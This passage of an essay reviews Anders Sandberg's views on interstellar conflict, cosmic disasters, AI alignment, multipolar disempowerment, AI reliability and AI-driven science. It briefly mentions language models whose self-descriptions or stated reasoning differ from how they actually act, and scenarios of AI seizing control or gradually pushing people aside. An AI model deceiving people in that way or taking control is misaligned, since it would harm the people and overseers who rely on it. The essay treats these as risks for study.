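½ × (9.8 × 10⁻⁶ m/s²) × (6.3 × 10⁸ s)² ≈ 2 × 10¹² metres,

or about 13 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The attacker doesn't know which way they went. Spreading the beam over everywhere they could be would leave it with about a fortieth of the strength of sunlight on Earth, which matches Sandberg's remark that the targets would merely see a beautiful bright star.

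The advantage shrinks quickly at shorter range. If the attacker were only one light year away, the same spacecraft would have two years to move and could get only a hundredth as far. The attacker could then cover the whole area the spacecraft could reach at more than 200 times the strength of sunlight, and the crew would need a much better engine to get far enough away in time.

A planet can't dodge, because anyone can predict its orbit. A space habitat is harder to hit, since shifting its course by 100 metres might make an asteroid miss. Inside information and a missile that can steer would both help an attacker. Sandberg admitted he hadn't worked out what the ultimate missile would be.

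He worries more about weapons made of information. The less an attacker knows about a target, the more energy the attack takes. Someone who knows exactly where a person is can use a narrow laser, while someone who knows only the general area has to blow it all up. An attacker who knows enough about what the person believes might need only a persuasive letter. Sandberg therefore thinks computer viruses and very clever ideas could be the most dangerous weapons. Distance gives little protection against them, because they can travel as ordinary messages and the target may choose to read them.

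### Fast projectiles and fear of attack

Wiblin raised an objection he remembered from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, that an attacker could plan in secret and then throw an object at a planet so fast that nobody there would have time to react. Light from the launch would arrive first, but a projectile travelling 10 light years at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about 37 days later, and the defenders might miss the light. Sandberg agreed that this would be devastating for a planet, but answered that most people in space could live on things that move. Wiblin added that defenders who saw the object early enough might deflect it with a laser.

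Some writers go further and argue that humanity shouldn't settle space at all. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, warned that technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. In a 2018 article, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that distant colonies would come to differ in their bodies and beliefs, and that no central authority could keep the peace across such distances. Both see a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself frighten the others, so everyone arms. If striking first also brings a large advantage, even a colony that wants peace may decide to attack.

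Sandberg knows this argument and rejects it, because the supposed advantage disappears when targets can move. That is a good reply for a civilisation scattered between the stars, but a much weaker one for the first centuries of settlement, when nearly everyone would still live on Earth and its rivals would be in the same solar system. By his own account, attackers do best around planets and in crowded orbits. Humanity would have to survive that period before distance could protect it, and his physical arguments don't show how it would.

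### A war between two galaxies

The researcher Beren Millidge has worked through the case in which distance should help defenders most. Wiblin presented the analysis in a video in June 2026. It imagines two civilisations that each control a galaxy, about 2.5 million light years apart, and allows only known physics. Three weapons look possible:

- Lasers arrive without warning. If a whole galaxy of Dyson spheres fired together, they could destroy the Earth in a few milliseconds (Wiblin said microseconds). But the attacker would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, at a target with another 2.5 million years to move.
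- Projectiles near the speed of light can carry sensors and steer towards a target. At 90% of that speed, defenders who saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years of warning. They could use lasers to nudge the projectile aside, which takes far less energy than launching it.
- Invasion fleets have to slow down before they arrive. Their exhaust would give them away for thousands of years, and they would then face an entire galaxy's industry without supplies from home.

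Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would survive and that an attacker would lose more than it gained from conquest. Each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first. An attacker who wanted destruction for its own sake might still attack, and self-copying machines that entered unnoticed would be a serious threat.

This supports Sandberg's main point about distance and movement, and answers part of his question about the ultimate missile. It also exposes a problem with the futures he describes, because his favourite power stations surround stars and black holes and would be among the easiest targets. Millidge's defenders keep nothing valuable around stars or black holes, because an attacker can predict where these will be. They take hydrogen out of the stars and live in billions of moving habitats, although Dyson spheres would use the energy more efficiently. Sandberg's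 civilisations may therefore not be able to be both rich and hard to hit.

Millidge's result also assumes that both sides have reached the limits of technology. A civilisation with a billion-year head start might launch more projectiles than a younger one could deflect. The long warning times come from the distance between galaxies, so they don't apply to a war between neighbouring stars. Sandberg was much less certain about that kind of war.

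If first settlers keep what they take, the case for waiting before expanding is weaker, because latecomers might find every galaxy occupied. This matters only if other civilisations are close enough to reach them first.

### Disasters that spread at the speed of light

Some disasters could cross a galaxy without anyone aiming them. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a small region dropped to a lower one, it would form a bubble that grew in every direction at almost the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Nobody could dodge it, because it would arrive with almost no warning.

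Sandberg called vacuum decay "only a local problem", since the expansion of the universe would keep a bubble of decayed vacuum from reaching everything. He is right, but a bubble that started on Earth would cross the Milky Way within 100,000 years and could eventually destroy billions of other galaxies.

Some evidence suggests that such a disaster would be hard to cause. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at higher energies than particle accelerators reach, without causing one. Their argument covers only events that have already occurred in nature, and an advanced civilisation might do something new.

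If anyone could trigger vacuum decay, having backup civilisations would make it more likely. Suppose 100 civilisations share a galaxy and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering it every year. Together they create the shared yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 described earlier, which cuts the chance that at least one of them survives 1,000 years from 97% to about 36%. Adding more civilisations would soon reduce that chance further.

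Sandberg's best future includes a partial answer, because some of its settlers go to the farthest parts of the reachable universe so that intelligence survives somewhere. Once the expansion of the universe has put two settlements permanently out of each other's reach, a bubble that starts at one can't get to the other, but neither could resettle the other if it were destroyed.

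## What he says about AI and other threats to humanity

In 2018 Sandberg explained why 70 years without a nuclear war may make the world look safer than it is. If a war had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count the years. He told Wiblin and Harris that the record alone suggests a risk of 0.1% to 1% a year. That range is slightly low. If every yearly risk from 0 to 100% starts out equally likely, as he assumed, 70 peaceful years give a median of 1% and a mean of 1.4%. He then looked at near misses, such as the night in 1983 when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that an apparent American attack was a false alarm. If survivorship were hiding a large danger, near misses should seem rare in the years with the most warheads, since few people would have lived to report them. He found roughly the opposite and concluded that correcting for the bias probably wouldn't even double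 the estimated risk, though he called this very weak evidence. He had also modelled a world in which dictators don't age. They would hold power for about 16 years on average instead of about 12, a small increase because rivals remove most dictators before they die of old age. But the average doesn't show how long a rare ruler could last if nobody managed to remove him, and rivals who don't age could also wait longer to act.

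### How language models changed his view

When Sandberg began thinking about AI safety in the late 1990s, he expected AI to develop from logic programs and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. He feared such a system might not even grasp that people existed. By 2012 he was discussing humanity's chances of surviving the singularity, the point when technology starts advancing too fast for people to follow. His colleagues in Oxford also worried about AI built from large neural networks, because nobody would be able to understand or align it. For a long time this worry made many of them wary of research on brain emulation, one of Sandberg's favourite ideas.

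In the Future of Life Institute interview of July 2025, Sandberg said it had proved surprisingly easy to get a fair amount of alignment in language models just from human-written text. But the models are enormous neural networks, and researchers are only starting to work out what happens inside them. He warned that a model can generate text that describes it as friendly and still act differently, and he doubts that the reasoning in a model's output is always what produced its answer.

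### How good advisers could lead to a bad outcome

Sandberg thinks a single AI could still seize control. But he expects most of the risk to come from a multipolar scenario, in which there are many powerful AI systems and no single one in control. He gave Docker an example in which every system is aligned:

1. Companies get AI advisers that give very good advice.
2. One good piece of advice is to fire managers who ignore the advisers. Companies that do this make more money, and the rest fall behind.
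3. Everyone gets a swarm of AI assistants. Two calendar programs work out that their owners should meet, suggest it and find a time. More and more decisions begin in software, and people mostly approve them.
4. Together, the assistants behave like a market, which can push towards results that nobody in it wants. They do so at electronic speed.
5. The price of nickel rises so far that AI companies start mining the asteroid belt, and nobody can really explain why.

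By this point people are still formally in charge, but they would have to act together against a system they all depend on.

Docker objected that someone from 1800 might also think today's world had gone badly wrong. Sandberg answered that people reached modern values, such as gender equality, through long arguments with each other, whereas software would produce the changes he fears. His answer is only partly convincing, because the Industrial Revolution didn't come about through such arguments either. Sandberg himself said that Europe's kings would have opposed it if they had seen what was coming.

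A better answer is that earlier changes still needed people to carry them out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published six months before the interview, argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because they can't run without them. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, people lose the influence their wages gave them, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has little reason to listen to voters. The paper also includes Sandberg's second step, since companies that insist on close human oversight lose to those that give it up. But its argument doesn't depend on his mysterious new goal, because the ordinary pursuit of profit and power is enough to push people aside once nobody needs their work.

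Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, and he expects fear of AI to cause serious conflict long before people lose control. Sandberg also expects resistance. Intensive care units around the world adopted the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, within 10 years because it didn't change anyone's work, while keyhole surgery took a generation because surgeons had to work differently. Sandberg thinks doctors and lawyers will lobby hard to keep AI from replacing them.

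Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A country that holds back may also fall behind its rivals. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth slide into powerlessness unlikely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

Another objection, specific to Sandberg's version, is that aligned and clever advisers should notice the drift and warn people. A warning wouldn't be enough, because a company that changed course alone would still lose money. But the advisers could also help companies and governments negotiate binding agreements. The argument therefore depends on whether AI makes people better at cooperating as quickly as it makes them better at competing. Early in the interview, Sandberg warned that it might not, and that the world could then shake itself apart.

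He also described the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to avoid building one powerful agent. One module would make plans, another would judge them and a third would carry out the chosen one. This lowers the risk of a single AI taking over, but the other disaster Sandberg described would happen in a world of many specialised systems.

In unNatural Selection he named unaligned AI as his main worry. He imagined very capable systems that don't care about people and cover the planet with solar panels and computers. He has also described a disaster caused by aligned AI. The two statements can be reconciled if "unaligned" can describe all of a society's software taken together, and he told Docker that the whole can be unaligned even when every part is aligned. But the two dangers call for different remedies. In unNatural Selection he recommended better alignment methods and fail-safes, which he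 compared to seatbelts. These would do little if each system already does what its user wants.

### Locking in values, and making autonomy optional

Sandberg says AI could also lock in today's values. His example is a language model that will help with a novel but not with its sex scene, which he blames on American companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. If writers leave such scenes out, the next models will learn from text that contains fewer of them. People can avoid such restrictions by running their own models, but that also makes it harder to stop someone from designing a weapon at home.

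The idea of making values permanent frightens him, because if the Romans had fixed theirs, compassion would count for little today. He would make only a few exceptions, such as ruling out civilisations that are cruel or risk extinction. Even these exceptions are hard to write down, because people still disagree about whether prisons or factory farms are cruel, and a rule precise enough to enforce would settle those arguments.

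Sandberg's book with Cyril Holm, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, examines whether AI would solve humanity's problems if it were aligned well enough for people to survive. According to the Foresight Institute's abstract for a talk of the same title, no one can plan a whole society in their head, so people developed queues, laws and markets that do part of the thinking for them. These institutions work because individuals make their own choices. But if they count as extensions of human thought, software can extend it too, and may do so better. Human autonomy would then be optional rather than essential for producing material wealth.

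But markets also reveal what people want, so an economy without human workers might still need human choices. AI would have to predict those choices very well to make them unnecessary. In that case, people would keep their freedom only if they valued it for its own sake and had the power to insist on it. According to the abstract, coordination will also be "vastly enhanced". That would help people escape Sandberg's multipolar disaster but make their own decisions less necessary.

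### Superintelligence in 2030 and a familiar world in 2040

Sandberg told Docker that even with superintelligence in 2030, the world might still look much the same in 2040. A smarter customer would still have to wait just as long for a cargo ship from Taiwan. The AI could invent a cargo airship, but someone would have to test it and regulators would have to approve it. Data centres take years to build, and some German contracts still need the proper stamps and seals.

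He expects the biggest changes in new companies. An engineer who has lost his job could start a rival firm with a million virtual employees, while the old firm's managers protect their own positions. Governments would change more slowly because new countries seldom appear. Sandberg cited Charles Stross's novel *Halting State*, in which Edinburgh looks as it did 20 years earlier but runs on completely different technology. People could lose control without seeing much change around them, which makes his multipolar scenario more worrying.

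He also said that using 100 times as much energy would warm the Earth by about one degree, however clean the source, because the energy ends up as heat. The world now uses about 19.5 trillion watts. A hundred times that, spread over the Earth's surface, is 3.8 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight and sends the same amount back into space, as an object at 255 kelvin would. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the warming is

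ΔT ≈ (255/4) × (3.8/240) ≈ 1.0 degree.

His figure of one degree is probably too low by a factor of about three. It would be right if nothing else changed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about the same amount of heat, and climate scientists expect that to cause roughly three degrees of warming. Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

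Waste heat wouldn't be a constraint by 2040, because energy use would have to grow by 58% a year to increase a hundredfold in a decade. In the longer run, Sandberg would move data centres into orbit, although cooling them there is difficult because heat can escape only by radiation. A perfect radiator at 20°C gives off about 420 watts per square metre from each side, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need about 12 hectares of panels.

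### Reliability and the majority vote

Docker suggested that AI is safe if people can predict what it will do. Sandberg prefers reliability, which means being able to trust a system without knowing exactly what it will do. Children can't always predict their parents, but they can rely on good ones to try to help. A fully predictable system could never produce a new idea, and a society that depends on everything being predictable copes badly with surprises. His example of a reliable system is the internet, which keeps working because its designers assumed that some machines on it would fail or be malicious.

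Sandberg thinks AI may cross a reliability threshold within a few years, after which people could make it almost as reliable as they liked. He got the idea from John von Neumann, who wanted to build a larger computer when people told him that its valves would always be breaking. Von Neumann's answer was to replace each part with three and take a majority vote. If each part fails independently 10% of the time and the vote itself is perfect, the chance that at least two fail is

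3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Three such groups voting together would fail only 0.23% of the time. But the vote has to be reliable too. If it also gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, a group would fail about 12% of the time, more often than a single part.

Copies of one AI model aren't independent, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 10% failure rate comes from mistakes all the copies make together. Three copies would then fail 5.8% of the time, and adding more copies could not bring the rate below 5%. Different models would do better, but many have learned from similar text.

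One measure of how close AI is to the threshold is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people usually take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, a rate that would take it past 24 hours by November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models were still getting better fast but had become harder to measure.

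Half the time is far from reliable. In a 2025 analysis of AI agents' "half-life", Toby Ord suggested that their success falls with the length of a task roughly as it would under a constant hazard. Sandberg made the same assumption when he talked to Docker. For a model with a 24-hour horizon, the longest task that it would complete 80% of the time is then

24 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 7.7 hours,

and for 99% it is only 21 minutes.

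Voting doesn't help with the longest tasks. On 24-hour tasks, each of this model's attempts fails half the time, and so does a majority vote of three. But if a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, three independent attempts succeed 87.5% of the time. This makes Sandberg's threshold more plausible for programming and mathematics than for work that is hard to check. Newsroom America describes a trial in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI has become much more reliable since Sandberg spoke, but steady improvement isn't evidence that it has crossed a threshold.

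Docker pointed out that more reliable AI would also be a more capable agent, and so possibly more dangerous. Sandberg agreed that people might not want reliability to rise too quickly. But he said that reliability is also necessary for safety, because a system that is safe only most of the time isn't safe.

### AI scientists

In a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested that science is slowing down because the remaining questions are hard for human brains, and that different kinds of minds might find them easier. Sandberg replied that people could test this soon. He said that even a fairly crude AI scientist would be evidence for the idea if it was different enough from people and solved a problem they couldn't.

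On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he had found the proof "working with Claude". He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the next day.

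The proof meets much of Sandberg's test, but a human and an AI found it together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer without an experiment.

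Sandberg also wondered whether some science wouldn't fit into human minds at all, and proposed an "AI explainer" to translate what it could. So far the explaining has gone badly. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This shows that people can know a result is true before they understand why, though someone may still find a short proof that people can understand. Sandberg told Docker that he might trust an economic theorem from a superintelligence if a proof-checker verified it, even if he couldn't follow the economics. He expected questions of right and wrong to be harder to check.

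He was less sure whether AI scientists would make science take off. If discoveries help people build more AI scientists, progress could speed up until everything knowable is known. But each discovery may also make the next one harder. A simple model of knowledge K is

dK/dt = cKᵃ⁻ᵈ,

where c is a constant, a measures how much knowledge helps to build better scientists and d how quickly problems get harder. If a − d is more than 1, K becomes infinite in a finite time, which in practice means that science hits some other limit. If it is less than 1, growth gradually slows in percentage terms. Sandberg saw no reason why a and d should be related, and said he didn't know which way it would go.

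The first part of this loop has started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that progress is about twice as fast as its historical pace, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now expect AI that could replace the company's human researchers in 2027, three years before the superintelligence in Docker's scenario. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. A doubling of speed is also weak evidence about d, because research can go faster for a while even if its problems are getting harder.
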